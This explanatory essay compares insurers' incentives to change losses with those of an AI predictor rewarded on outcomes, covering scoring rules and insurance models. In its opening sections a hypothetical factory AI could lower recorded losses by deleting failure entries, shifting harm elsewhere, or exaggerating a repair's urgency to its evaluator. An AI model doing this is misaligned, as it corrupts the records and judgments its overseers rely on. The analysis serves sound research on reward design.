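# When a predictor can change the outcome: insurance, moral hazard and AI systems rewarded on predictions

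## Insurers, forecasters and AI systems that can act on what they predict

Anyone whose earnings depend on how a prediction turns out has a reason to change the event if they can. Suppose a factory installs an AI system to predict which of its machines will break down. At first the system only gives each machine a probability of failure every month. Later the managers also let it order repairs, slow machines down, and edit the failure log, which they use to judge its performance. The system can now influence whether a machine breaks down, and its reward depends on the result.

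Insurers have long been in a similar position. An insurer predicts losses, earns more when they turn out low, and can act to change them, for instance by inspecting a building or disputing a claim. The economics of insurance and the mathematical theory of scored forecasts both help to work out which outcomes such a party will try to bring about, and when this benefits the people it serves.

### The basic terms

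The *predictor* is the insurer, human forecaster or AI system that forecasts an outcome and earns a reward that depends on it. The *principal* is the person or body that the predictor should serve, here the factory's owner. An *intervention* is an act by the predictor that changes the outcome or the record of it. Ordering a repair and editing the log are both interventions.

Some researchers have proposed AI systems that would not intervene at all. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes this design, "oracle AI", as a system that makes forecasts but does not autonomously pursue goals. Even an oracle can change events if people read its forecasts and react. The factory's system was close to an oracle until the managers gave it control of the machines.

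The *expected loss* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a machine has a 5% chance of failing each month, and a failure costs $20,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a month. A single machine will lose either nothing or $20,000, but the average over hundreds of machines that fail independently will be close to $1,000. Insurance depends on this regularity. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) describes how nineteenth-century insurers took from probability theory the idea that they could predict misfortunes in the aggregate well enough to charge for them in advance. The price they charge, the *premium*, usually exceeds the expected loss because the insurer has expenses and many buyers will pay extra to swap an uncertain cost for a fixed one.

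A forecaster can also earn a reward for accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* rewards forecasts so that a forecaster who cannot affect the event gets the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. Let *q* be those probabilities, *p* the ones it reports, and S(*p*, *q*) its expected score. The rule is proper if S(*q*, *q*) ≥ S(*p*, *q*) for all *p* and *q*, and strictly proper if the inequality is strict whenever *p* ≠ *q*.

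One such rule, the logarithmic score, equals the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose the factory's system estimates that a machine has a 20% chance of failing. If it reports 20%, its expected score is 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8, or about −0.50. If it reports 50%, its expected score is −0.69, and if it reports 5%, −0.64. The best possible score is zero, so the system's expected score is best when it reports its true estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers use the same formula, with the sign reversed, as the training loss for large language models.

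The comparison holds *q* fixed while the report varies. A system that can repair or wreck the machine can also change *q*. If it makes the result certain, it can score zero, which is better than the expected score of any honest forecast made while the result is uncertain.

### Moral hazard in the customer, and the insurer's own incentive

The best-known incentive problem in insurance is *moral hazard*, which usually means that customers have less incentive to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it. For example, a factory owner who is fully insured against breakdowns may put off oiling the machines.

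*Betting on risk changes the world* (Harford, 2026) describes a much more extreme case from the Florida panhandle, where life insurers discovered in the early 1960s that they were paying out vast sums for "loss of limb". One man who lost a foot was carrying a tourniquet and had policies with several dozen companies. Another shot off his own foot twelve hours after buying insurance, supposedly while aiming at a squirrel. Insurers suspected fraud but had great trouble proving it. *Errol Morris* (2020), an episode of the podcast Criminal about a film-maker who went to the town at the centre of the claims, quotes an insurance official on how hard it was to make a jury believe that a man would deliberately maim himself.

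If the suspicions were right, these claims involved much more than carelessness. Ordinary cover reduces the loss from an accident, but someone with several dozen policies may profit from one. The insurers struggled in court because they could see that a foot was missing but not why.

The meaning of "moral hazard" has changed over time. The earliest use that Baker found is in an American fire-insurance guide of 1862. At that time, insurers applied the term to people as well as to situations. Aetna's 1867 guide told agents to consider the moral hazard first, and to ask whether the applicant had good habits, was a stranger in the area, or had been trying to sell the business. Insurers would charge the owner of a wooden building a higher premium, but, at least officially, they would not insure an applicant of doubtful character at any price. The guide also warned against any contract that would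 let the customer profit from a loss, as the Florida policyholders seem to have done by stacking their policies.

Economists dropped the part about character in the 1960s. Kenneth Arrow, writing about health care in 1963, used "moral hazard" to mean the effect of insurance on incentives. Mark Pauly replied that people who seek more treatment when insurance pays are responding rationally to a lower price, which has little to do with morality. Arrow objected that an economy needs enough trust between principal and agent that the agent will not cheat even when cheating would benefit him. Pauly's view was more influential. Baker summarizes the economists' version as the claim that protecting people from the consequences of loss leads to more loss.

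Arrow also suggested that moral hazard could arise wherever one party acts on behalf of another, and later economists, particularly Joseph Stiglitz, worked this out formally. In this broader sense, moral hazard also exists inside insurance companies. Nineteenth-century agents earned a commission, commonly 15%, on the premiums they collected, apparently regardless of claims, so they had a reason to sign up applicants whom head office had told them to refuse. Siegelman (2020), in *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, argues that this broader kind of moral hazard is important and widespread.

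The wider usage is reasonable, but it blurs an important difference for AI systems. The customer takes too little care because someone else bears the loss, whereas the insurer has a reason to interfere because it bears the part of the loss that reaches its own accounts. A larger deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays) may make the customer more careful, but it doesn't stop an insurer from disputing valid claims. The factory's AI system is in the insurer's position, so it is clearer to use "moral hazard" only for the customer's side and to call the insurer's side the predictor's incentive to intervene.

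### Three ways of rewarding a predictor

What the factory's system has reason to do with its powers depends on how it earns its reward.

A system scored on accuracy gains from anything that makes events easier to predict, so a machine that breaks down on schedule is as good for its score as one that never breaks down. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) raise this problem for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. If a company lets its employees bet on whether a new product will succeed, an employee who has bet against it can profit from sabotage, and a market on terrorist attacks could reward terrorism. A forecaster can also influence events through its advice. Suppose a manager asks the system what would happen if the factory kept an old pump or bought a new one. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that an agent optimising for accuracy has an incentive to steer the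 decision-maker towards the more predictable action, which here would probably be keeping the old pump, even if the new one is better.

An insurer's reward works differently. It keeps the difference between the premium, which rests on a predicted loss, and the loss it actually pays. The factory could copy this by setting aside $100,000 a month for failures across 100 machines and crediting the system with whatever is left. If recorded failures come to $60,000, the system gains $40,000. This pushes consistently towards lower recorded losses, which suits the owner far better than an accuracy score does, as long as a low record means few failures. (An insurer whose premiums fall along with its losses gains less from lowering them.)

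If the system also makes the prediction that sets the budget, it can gain $40,000 just by predicting $140,000. Competition limits how much an insurer can overstate its expected losses, because customers can buy elsewhere. The factory's system faces no such competition, so someone else has to set the number.

In the remaining arrangement, the system proposes an action, an evaluator (a person or another AI model) predicts how it will turn out, and the system's reward is that prediction. Suppose the system proposes replacing a bearing, and an engineer judges that this will save $5,000. The system gets credit for $5,000 even if the old bearing would have lasted for years. It gains nothing by editing the failure log afterwards, unless the engineer relies on the log when judging later proposals, but it could gain a lot by exaggerating the repair's urgency. The system therefore has an incentive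 to manipulate the evaluator's beliefs rather than the outcome, and the arrangement works about as well as the evaluator can judge proposals.

Oesterheld and Conitzer study a similar arrangement in *Decision Scoring Rules*. An expert recommends an action and predicts its result, the principal follows the recommendation, and the expert's payment depends on both the prediction and the actual result. Paying the expert only after the result is known makes it harder to profit from empty promises, but it also gives the expert a stake in the result again, and therefore an incentive to influence it.

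### Three ways to lower a recorded loss

A reward for low recorded losses leaves open how the record comes to be low.

*Loss prevention* makes the harm itself rarer or smaller. Insurers encourage it when they make cover conditional on smoke alarms or anti-theft devices.

In *loss shifting*, a predictor reduces its losses by moving the harm onto someone else. For example, a liability insurer, which covers customers against lawsuits, has a duty to defend them in court, and this duty can apply even when the insurer would not have to pay the damages. Baker, Friedman and Logue, in *The Forfeiture of Coverage Defenses Rule*, consider a rule under which an insurer that refuses to defend a customer owes only the customer's actual legal bill. The insurer may then do better by refusing even when its duty is clear, because the customer bears the consequences of a bad defence.

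*Concealment* lowers the recorded loss without reducing the harm. Harford describes a similar case outside insurance, on the prediction market Polymarket. Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at The Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile struck near Jerusalem. People had bet a great deal of money on whether it had, and Fabian received bribe offers and then death threats to make him change the report. Changing it could have altered how the bets were settled, even though the missile had already landed.

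In the factory all three methods can leave the same entry in the log. Suppose a machine is about to fail, at a cost of $20,000. With some made-up but plausible figures, the possibilities look like this:

| What the system does | Failure cost in the log | Cost outside the log | Total cost to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Replaces a worn bearing in time (prevention) | $0 | $2,000 for the repair | $2,000 |
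| Slows the machine, so that orders go out late (shifting) | $0 | $25,000 in the sales department | $25,000 |
| Lets the machine fail and deletes the entry (concealment) | $0 | $20,000, unrecorded | $20,000 |

If the reward depends only on the log, the system gets the same reward for the repair, the slowdown and the deletion, even though the slowdown costs the owner more than the breakdown would have. If the $2,000 for the repair comes out of the system's own budget, the repair is the least rewarding of the three.

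### How far the comparison holds

The comparison between insurers and AI systems is an analogy that combines the economics of insurance, the theory of scoring rules and research on trained models, and each part needs its own test.

Even people do not always act on an incentive that exists on paper. Baker lists six assumptions behind the economists' claim that insurance increases losses, including that money makes up for the loss, that the insured person controls what happens, and that the insurer pays whether or not that person took care. Where these assumptions fail, the claim weakens. For most people, money does not make up for losing a foot, which is presumably why the Florida claims are so unusual. Baker reads the evidence as showing that insurance changes what people do to recover from a loss more than what they do to prevent one. Health insurance, for example, may not make anyone sicker,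 but people who have it may well see the doctor more often. For the factory's system, it similarly matters how much control it has over the machines and whether its reward depends on how it reduced the losses.

In their work on scoring rules, Oesterheld and colleagues assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to an AI model and that the model chooses its reports to maximise its expected score. People who run an insurance company want its profits, or at least their share of them, whereas an AI system does not receive its score as income. Training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely, and experiments are needed to find out whether this produces a system that interferes with outcomes.

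Basic language-model training gives little evidence about it either way, because the model predicts the next word of a text that already exists, and no prediction can alter that text. The factory's system is different if its training continues on the job, because it could have prevented or caused some of the failures it learns from, or deleted them from the records.

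## How changing a risk affects an insurer's profit

When an insurer makes a loss less likely, its profit may rise or fall, depending mainly on whether it has already sold the policy and how freely it can set the price. Customers can also change the risk, and what they do is part of the insurer's reason to act.

### How cover changes the customer's care

Suppose a workshop has a 5% chance each year of a fire that would do $100,000 of damage. A yearly inspection of the wiring costs $800 and cuts the chance to 3%. Without insurance, the inspection is worth buying because it reduces the owner's expected loss by $2,000. With full cover, the insurer pays for any fire, so the owner gains nothing from spending the $800.

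Partial cover restores some of the incentive. If the owner bears 20% of any loss, the inspection saves the owner $400 a year on average, still less than it costs. It pays for itself only when the owner's share reaches 40%.

Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) note that insurers in competitive markets typically sell incomplete cover for this reason. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, show that full cover is never the best contract in the standard model when the insurer cannot observe care. A fully covered owner is equally well off with or without a fire, so bearing the first few dollars of a loss adds almost no risk, but it makes the owner take more care, which lowers the premium. Parra and Winter also show that some cover is always better than none. An uninsured owner faces a serious risk, so even a little cover helps, and the insurer bears almost none of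 the cost of carelessness when cover is that small.

The best form of partial cover depends on whether care makes a loss less likely or makes it smaller. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, called the first "self-protection" (a burglar alarm, for example) and the second "self-insurance" (a fire sprinkler). If care affects only the chance of an accident, the best contract is a deductible with full cover above it, a result that Parra and Winter credit to Bengt Holmström. Making the owner pay more for a bigger fire would serve no purpose if the owner cannot influence its size. If care affects only the size of the loss, the best contract gives full cover for small losses and partial cover for large ones. Insurers do not sell such policies, and Parra and Winter conclude only that deductibles are a poor way to get people to limit damage.

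This changes if the insurer can see what the customer does, a case that *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) treats separately. An insurer that can check whether the inspection took place could charge $5,000 without it and $3,000 with it, leaving out the insurer's expenses. Even with full cover, the owner then saves $2,000 on the premium by spending $800 on the inspection. Ehrlich and Becker had already pointed out that insurance can encourage self-protection as well as discourage it. The effect depends on whether the premium falls when the customer takes more care.

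Insurance can lead to more care than there would be without it. A business with only $10,000 in assets might have a 5% chance of doing $100,000 of damage to its neighbours. It cannot lose more than it has, so cutting the chance to 3% is worth just $200 to it. If the law makes it insure the full $100,000 and the insurer can observe its precautions, the same cut lowers its premium by $2,000. If the insurer cannot observe them, compulsory cover removes even the $200 incentive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise finds that insurance requirements tend to improve incentives when insurers can observe care and weaken them when they cannot. According to an article from the Cato Institute, insurance can reduce moral hazard and in some cases solve it. This requires an insurer with a reason to want fewer losses.

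### After the sale

Once the insurer has fixed the premium *R*, it does have such a reason. Let *p* be the probability of the loss, *L* its size, and *c* what the insurer spends on prevention. Its expected profit on a policy with full cover is

profit = *R* − *pL* − *c*

If the insurer reduces the workshop's risk from 5% to 3%, its expected payout falls from $5,000 to $3,000. Its gain is $2,000 minus the cost of reducing the risk, or $1,200 if it pays for the $800 inspection itself. The owner would not have paid for the inspection, because full cover moved the incentive to reduce the risk from the owner to the insurer.

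An insurer may gain only part of the benefit of reducing a risk. Suppose that rewiring a building costs $10,000 and prevents $2,000 of expected damage a year for ten years. An insurer that covers 80% of the damage saves only $1,600 a year. The length of the contract matters more. The rewiring prevents $20,000 of expected damage in total, but an insurer with a one-year policy can count on only the first year's savings, which are $2,000 if it covers all the damage. At renewal, a rival that can see the new wiring will offer the owner a lower premium, and the first insurer must match it or lose the customer.

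The factory's AI system from the earlier example keeps whatever remains of a fixed monthly budget for breakdowns, so it is in the position of an insurer that has already sold a policy. If the managers cut the budget after every good month, the system has little reason to make repairs whose benefits last for years.

### Before the sale

The calculation is different for an insurer that can change the risk before it sets its price, because people who expect fewer fires will pay less for fire insurance. *Insurance Markets with Loss-Prevention Activity* (Schlesinger and Venezian, 1986) examines this case. It lets the insurer charge whatever the market will bear, whereas most earlier work assumed that insurers price policies according to their costs.

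In the simplest version, a single insurer sells full cover to identical customers who are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Everyone knows the risk, and the insurer can change *p* at no cost. It charges the highest premium that customers will accept, which is the one that leaves them indifferent between buying and going without. If *W* is a customer's wealth and U measures how much the customer values it, this premium satisfies

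U(*W* − *R*) = (1 − *p*) U(*W*) + *p* U(*W* − *L*)

The insurer's profit per policy is *R* − *pL*, the amount that customers pay beyond their expected loss. This is the *risk premium*. At *p* = 0 there is nothing to insure and nobody pays anything. At *p* = 1 the loss is certain, so a customer would pay exactly *L* and the insurer would hand it straight back. In between, customers pay extra to be rid of the uncertainty. The insurer's profit therefore starts at zero, rises to a peak and falls to zero again. (A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has the opposite preference, and does best at the two ends.)

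Schlesinger and Venezian (1990), in *Ex ante loss control by insurers*, located the peak by assuming constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a customer's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how rich the customer is. The utility function is U(*W*) = 1 − e^(−θ*W*), where a larger θ means a more cautious customer. With this function, wealth cancels out of the equation above and leaves

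e^(θ*R*) = 1 + *p*(e^(θ*L*) − 1)

Taking logarithms gives the premium:

*R*(*p*) = (1/θ) ln[1 + *p*(e^(θ*L*) − 1)]

Profit is highest where a small increase in *p* adds as much to the premium as it does to expected claims, so the derivative of *R* with respect to *p* must equal *L*:

(e^(θ*L*) − 1) / (θ[1 + *p*(e^(θ*L*) − 1)]) = *L*

Solving for *p* gives the most profitable probability of loss:

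*p*\* = 1/(θ*L*) − 1/(e^(θ*L*) − 1)

The value of *p*\* depends only on the product θ*L*. When θ*L* = 1, *p*\* is 1 − 1/1.718, or about 0.42. When θ*L* = 12, the second term is tiny, and *p*\* is about 0.08.

For the workshop's $100,000 loss and θ*L* = 1, the formula for the premium gives these figures:

| Chance of a fire | Expected loss | Most a customer will pay | Insurer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
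| 3% | $3,000 | $5,026 | $2,026 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $8,242 | $3,242 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $29,539 | $9,539 |
| 41.8% (the peak) | $41,800 | $54,130 | $12,330 |
| 70% | $70,000 | $78,973 | $8,973 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

Cutting the risk from 5% to 3% after the sale is worth $2,000 to the insurer. Making the same cut before the sale reduces its profit by $1,216, even if the prevention is free, because customers will pay $3,216 less for cover that costs only $2,000 less to provide.

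For the same reason, the insurer would gain if a rare loss became more common. Raising the chance of fire from 5% to 6% adds $1,000 to expected claims but about $1,570 to what a customer will pay, so the insurer gains $570. Further increases add smaller and smaller gains until the risk reaches *p*\*, where the insurer's profit peaks. Raising the risk from 5% to *p*\* would earn the insurer another $9,088 per policy and cost each customer $45,888. The difference of $36,800 is the expected damage from the additional fires.

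If the risk starts above *p*\*, the insurer and its customers both want to lower it. At a 70% chance of fire, lowering the risk to *p*\* would raise the insurer's profit by about $3,400 and save each customer almost $25,000. But few people insure against events that happen to them in most years.

### Who benefits from the prevention

So far the insurer has changed the risk for everyone, including people who do not buy a policy. Schlesinger and Venezian's 1986 article also considers an insurer that can bundle prevention with its policy, an option that plays a key role in how it sets its price. If only policyholders get the wiring inspection, anyone who doesn't buy still faces a 5% risk. Customers will therefore still pay up to $8,242, while the insurer's expected claims fall to $3,000. The insurer gains $2,000, less the cost of the inspections, just as it would if it reduced the risk after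 the sale.

An insurer can limit building inspections to its own customers, but if it lobbies successfully for safer roads, everyone who uses them benefits. Schlesinger and Venezian give the example of insurers that lobbied the US Congress for compulsory airbags. The stated purpose was to reduce losses across society, but airbags also change the risk that drivers want to insure, which changes the profit from insuring it.

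Self-driving cars would change that risk much more. Soetevent and Zhou (2015), in *Loss Modification Incentives for Insurers Under Expected Utility and Loss Aversion*, note that the American insurer Cincinnati Financial Corporation warned investors that driverless cars could reduce demand for its products. Lower demand would give car insurers a reason to obstruct the technology, though Soetevent and Zhou say there is no direct evidence that insurers do so.

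### How common the insurer would like losses to be

The value of *p*\* depends on how people feel about risk, and economists disagree about how to describe that. Soetevent and Zhou calculated *p*\* under several sets of assumptions.

With constant absolute risk aversion, *p*\* approaches one half as the loss becomes very small and zero as it becomes very large. A monopolist therefore has more reason to prevent very large losses, such as hospital bills, than very small ones.

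Soetevent and Zhou then assumed constant *relative* risk aversion, under which people respond to the share of their wealth at stake. This assumption is more common in recent work on insurance. Under it, *p*\* is close to one half in most cases, and falls well below that only if people are highly risk-averse and could lose roughly 95% or more of their wealth. Soetevent and Zhou concede that this combination may not be so rare in practice, because people seem to be more risk-averse when the stakes are large.

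In simulated markets of 1,000 customers with different levels of risk aversion, typical of laboratory experiments, the insurer chose both the probability of a loss and the premium. The most profitable probability ranged from 0.49, when the loss was 1% of a customer's wealth, to 0.55, when it was 99%. About 80% of customers bought cover.

Finally, they used a model of loss aversion, in which people judge an outcome against what they expected and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Experiments typically find that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. With that figure, *p*\* lies between 0.4 and 0.5 if people buy cover shortly before they learn the outcome, as when renting a car or skis. If they buy long enough in advance to get used to the decision, *p*\* is exactly 0.5, however large the loss.

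Few everyday risks are close to 40%, so if these models are roughly right, an insurer with pricing power would usually profit from more frequent losses. That conclusion is much the same whichever model is used, which makes it more convincing than any of the individual figures.

### When a monopoly is better for customers

Schlesinger and Venezian showed that customers may be better off with a monopoly than with competing insurers. A monopolist charges more, but if the initial risk is above *p*\*, it has a reason to reduce the risk. Soetevent and Zhou worked out how high the initial risk must be for the reduction to compensate customers for the higher price.

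They compared two prices. The monopolist moves the risk to *p*\* and charges *R*(*p*\*). In a competitive market, the risk stays at its original level, *p*₀, and customers pay the expected loss, *p*₀*L*. Customers are fully covered in both cases, so only the price matters to them. They do better under monopoly if *p*₀*L* is greater than *R*(*p*\*), which means that the initial risk must exceed the threshold

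*p*c = *R*(*p*\*)/*L*

In one of Soetevent and Zhou's examples, θ = 0.3 and the loss is 40, so θ*L* = 12. The monopolist reduces the risk to about 8%, so cover costs it 3.3 on average, but it charges about 31.7. Competing insurers would charge that much only if the chance of loss were 79%, so customers would be better off with competition and no prevention unless the initial risk was above 79%.

The threshold is above 50% for every level of risk aversion and size of loss that Soetevent and Zhou examined, and above 70% in most of the cases with constant absolute risk aversion. For the workshop, with θ*L* = 1, it is 54%. Customers can gain from a monopolist's interest in prevention only where losses were already very common.

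The 79% case is not a realistic market, because hardly anyone would pay 31.7 to avoid an 8% chance of losing 40. Soetevent and Zhou attribute this to a known flaw in the assumption of constant absolute risk aversion, which implies that someone who turns down small bets would be absurdly cautious about large ones. The flaw makes low values of *p*\* look more common than they probably are, so it does not help the case for monopoly.

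### What competition changes

Under perfect competition, the premium equals the expected loss whatever the risk is. The workshop's owner pays $5,000 at a 5% risk and $20,000 at a 20% risk. The insurer makes no profit in either case, so it gains nothing by changing the risk before it sells the policy.

This removes the incentive to make losses more common, but also the incentive to pay for prevention that helps everyone. Suppose one insurer campaigns successfully for stricter wiring standards. Its rivals can immediately offer the new, lower premium without having paid for the campaign, so the insurer that paid cannot charge enough to recover its costs.

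Competition has much less effect after the sale. Even an insurer that expected no profit from a $5,000 premium will keep the $2,000 if it then lowers the risk, at least until the policy comes up for renewal. An insurer that can prevent fires cheaply in its customers' buildings can also win business by offering lower premiums than its rivals.

### Making losses larger

An insurer may also be able to influence what a loss costs, for example through its dealings with hospitals and repair shops. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2020), in *(Non-)Insurance Markets, Loss Size Manipulation and Competition*, extended the argument to this case and proved that a monopolist selling to risk-averse customers makes more profit the larger the possible loss. Profit peaks at some probability of loss but keeps rising with loss size, because a bigger loss never makes the outcome more certain. If the workshop fire would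 do $50,000 of damage instead of $100,000, with the chance still 5% and the owner's θ unchanged, the insurer's profit would be $692 instead of $3,242.

In a 1990 article, Schlesinger and Venezian found that insurers have an incentive to make small losses smaller and large losses larger. Presumably this is because it concentrates the damage in a few disasters, which risk-averse people will pay most to insure against.

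Hinloopen and Soetevent add that people do not insure small losses, such as a lost umbrella, even at a fair price, because the trouble of buying a policy outweighs the benefit. There is therefore no market for insurance against losses below some threshold. An insurer with enough influence over costs could create a market by raising the loss above that threshold. Competition would then bring premiums down to the expected loss, but it would not eliminate the loss. If uninsured people also benefit from cheaper repairs, competing insurers will reduce the loss only to the threshold, because below it they would have no customers. If each insurer can negotiate low repair prices for its own customers only, those prices do not reduce uninsured people's need for insurance, and in theory competition drives both repair prices and premiums to zero.

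They tested these predictions in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. Students played insurers and customers for 30 rounds, in markets with five customers and one or two insurers. Each customer started each round with €20 and had a 60% chance of a loss. The insurers chose the premium and the size of the loss, from zero to €20, and changing the loss cost them nothing. In one version with two insurers, uninsured customers always faced a €20 loss, and the insurers chose only the cost of covering their own customers' losses.

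In the last 15 rounds, the averages were as follows:

| Market | Loss if uninsured | Premium | Insurers' expected profit | Customer's expected earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One insurer | €16.44 | €11.59 | €4.59 | €9.22 |
| Two insurers, same loss for everyone | €7.71 | €4.99 | −€0.12 | €15.36 |
| Two insurers, cheaper repairs for their own customers | €20 (fixed) | €3.54 | €7.27 | €16.21 |

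Insurers without competitors could have set the loss to zero, which would have let customers keep all €20, but they set it near the maximum. Competition helped customers a great deal, but the loss stayed well above zero even when insurers made no profit. One student explained afterwards that offering a smaller loss for a higher premium had failed because customers were too tempted to go without insurance. Hinloopen and Soetevent reasonably conclude that low profits do not prove that insurers are doing all they can to keep costs down.

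The experiment shows that people find the profitable strategy when it is easy, free and allowed. It can't show how often those conditions hold for real insurers. Hinloopen and Soetevent offer the Dutch market for windscreen repairs as a possible case. The largest repair firm had about half the market and contracts with every insurer, yet it charged €494 for a windscreen replacement that would typically cost about €250. The insurers may have bargained badly, or they may have chosen the firm for its quality, as they said. As Hinloopen and Soetevent acknowledge, nobody can observe what repairs would have cost if the insurers had behaved differently.

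### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model assumes that the insurer can change the risk for free, that customers have full cover, and that everyone has full information.

Costs make the insurer less likely to raise or lower the risk. In the workshop example, raising the risk from 5% to 6% brings in $570 per policy, so the insurer would not do it if it cost more than that. This gives some protection against sabotage but none against neglect, because an insurer that would lose money by making fires rarer can do nothing at no cost.

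The earlier finding was that insurers should not offer full cover when they cannot observe care. The model can still assume full cover because it also assumes full information, which removes moral hazard. With partial cover, the insurer would earn a risk premium on only part of each loss, and customers who noticed a growing danger would have more reason to protect themselves. Both effects should reduce the profit from raising the risk, though it is hard to say by how much without a model that includes them.

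Full information is probably the least realistic of the three. If customers do not notice that their risk has fallen, they will keep paying the old premium, and prevention becomes profitable even before the sale. But Soetevent and Zhou observe that an insurer that cannot change the actual risk may still gain by making customers think it is higher. If the workshop's owner believes that a 5% risk is 10%, the owner will pay up to $15,857, and the insurer's expected profit is $10,857. Actually raising the risk to 10% would yield an expected profit of only $5,857, since the insurer would have to pay for the extra fires, and would presumably be much harder than misleading the owner.

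Schlesinger and Venezian did not expect insurers to make losses more common, even where their model implied that doing so would be profitable. They wrote in their 1990 article that this would be "likely to meet with public resistance and possible regulatory restraint", and the 1986 article makes a similar point. They therefore concentrated on cases in which the insurer wants to reduce the risk.

This answer is reasonable when the insurer would have to act visibly, such as by lobbying against airbags. Soetevent and Zhou doubt that it covers other cases. Insurers are happy to advertise the losses they prevent, but outsiders are unlikely to notice when an insurer decides against preventing a loss or quietly tries to raise the risk. Soetevent and Zhou give no clear-cut example of an insurer that has done this, and say they aimed to show that the incentive exists in theory.

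## What insurers do in practice: prevent, shift or conceal losses

Insurers prevent some losses, and some of their successes are well documented. They also refuse claims and help customers escape blame, which can save the insurer as much money as preventing an accident. Legal scholars disagree about which kind of conduct is more typical, partly because good measurements are scarce.

### How insurers can make people safer

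Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers could regulate some risky behaviour better than governments do, because they are better at collecting the information a regulator needs. To set a price, an insurer needs records of how often warehouses burn down, and it can use the same records to check whether sprinklers help. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that insurers have more reason than government agencies to use the information well, since an insurer that requires cheap precautions can charge less than its rivals.

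Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways liability insurers manage their customers' behaviour. Insurers set prices according to risk, choose whom to insure, write conditions into contracts, handle claims, advise on preventing losses, pay for research and education, and deal with public regulators. Advice on prevention is less common than pricing or claims handling, and only some insurers and trade associations do research or lobby for safety rules. Baker and Swedloff warn that insurers have other reasons for all of these activities, so the list does not show how many accidents the activities prevent.

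The simplest way for insurers to prevent losses is through prices. American car insurers often take 20% off the premium if the owner fits Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car. Lojack deters thieves in general, so it also protects the neighbours' cars. An insurer that covers most of the street has a reason to pay for that wider protection, while a single owner does not. Customers can still turn down the discount if the device would cost them more than it saves.

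Insurers can also look at how a customer runs its business. Those that cover pollution send engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste, and those that cover manufacturers review product designs and warning labels. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a particularly thorough insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs its own nuclear engineers, regularly inspects the nuclear power plants it covers, and bases each plant's premium partly on the results.

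Some safety work helps the whole industry. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they ran such tests long before the federal government did. Many of the standards in American fire codes also came from insurers.

Insurers also have power over how claims are handled. An insurer can choose the repair firm, and a liability insurer usually controls its customer's defence in court and can settle without the customer's consent. This control reduces what the insurer pays after the harm has occurred. It may also reduce the harm, for example when prompt repairs stop a leak from spreading, but the insurer saves money even when it doesn't.

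Insurers carry out direct inspections less often than one might expect. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, suggests that American law may be partly responsible. In most states, an insurer that inspects carelessly may have to compensate people whom a proper inspection would have protected. For example, if an insurer's engineer overlooks a cracked boiler that later explodes and injures a passer-by, the passer-by may be able to sue the insurer. The insurer would have avoided this risk by never sending an engineer. Some states have exempted insurers from such claims, which encourages inspections but gives insurers less reason to do them properly.

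### Measured effects

Some car insurers offer a possible discount to drivers who let them monitor their driving. Trout cites research by Jin and Vasserman on such programmes in the United States. It found that safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and that those who did became 30% safer still.

Suppose that, for every 1,000 drivers, those who refuse monitoring have 60 accidents a year, while those who accept had 50 before they signed up and have 35 afterwards. Comparing the two groups would make monitoring appear to prevent 25 accidents a year, when it prevents 15. The other ten are a difference that existed before monitoring began, because careful drivers were more willing to join.

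The 30% figure applies to drivers who volunteered to be monitored. They may respond more strongly than drivers who dislike monitoring, so an insurer that made it compulsory might get a smaller improvement. The volunteers also knew they were being monitored, and they may drive less carefully once the monitoring stops.

As the title of Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* suggests, a driver who accepts monitoring gives up some privacy for a chance of a lower premium. The insurer may also find other uses for the data. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) gives the example of dashboard cameras, whose footage can show that the customer caused an accident and so justify a higher premium. Refusing monitoring could also become expensive. If careful drivers accept it, the remaining drivers are riskier on average, which gives the insurer grounds to charge them more, including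 any careful drivers who refused only to protect their privacy.

Evidence from workplaces is more dramatic but harder to interpret. In the 1910s, American states began to make employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and employers bought insurance against this. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers' inspectors and safety engineers much of the credit for a 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. They may well deserve some of it, but factories also changed a great deal in those years, and the figure isn't compared with the change at similar firms without insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue mention more direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied premiums to each employer's past claims, especially at larger firms.

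The results for pollution are mixed. According to Trout's 2025 review, insurance seems to reduce disasters such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, Chen and colleagues found signs that insurance made firms less careful, while Shi and colleagues found at best a small improvement under a Chinese insurance scheme. Trout also cites Cohen and Dehejia, who found strong evidence that drivers take less care when they have car insurance.

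### Repairing the damage that insurance does

Abraham and Schwarcz call the claim that insurers act as regulators the "regulation thesis", and they doubt that it holds very often. According to Trout, sceptics like them see insurers' safety work as a partial remedy for a problem that insurance itself created. In the workshop example, an insurer that requires the wiring inspection makes a fire less likely, but an uninsured owner would have paid for the inspection anyway.

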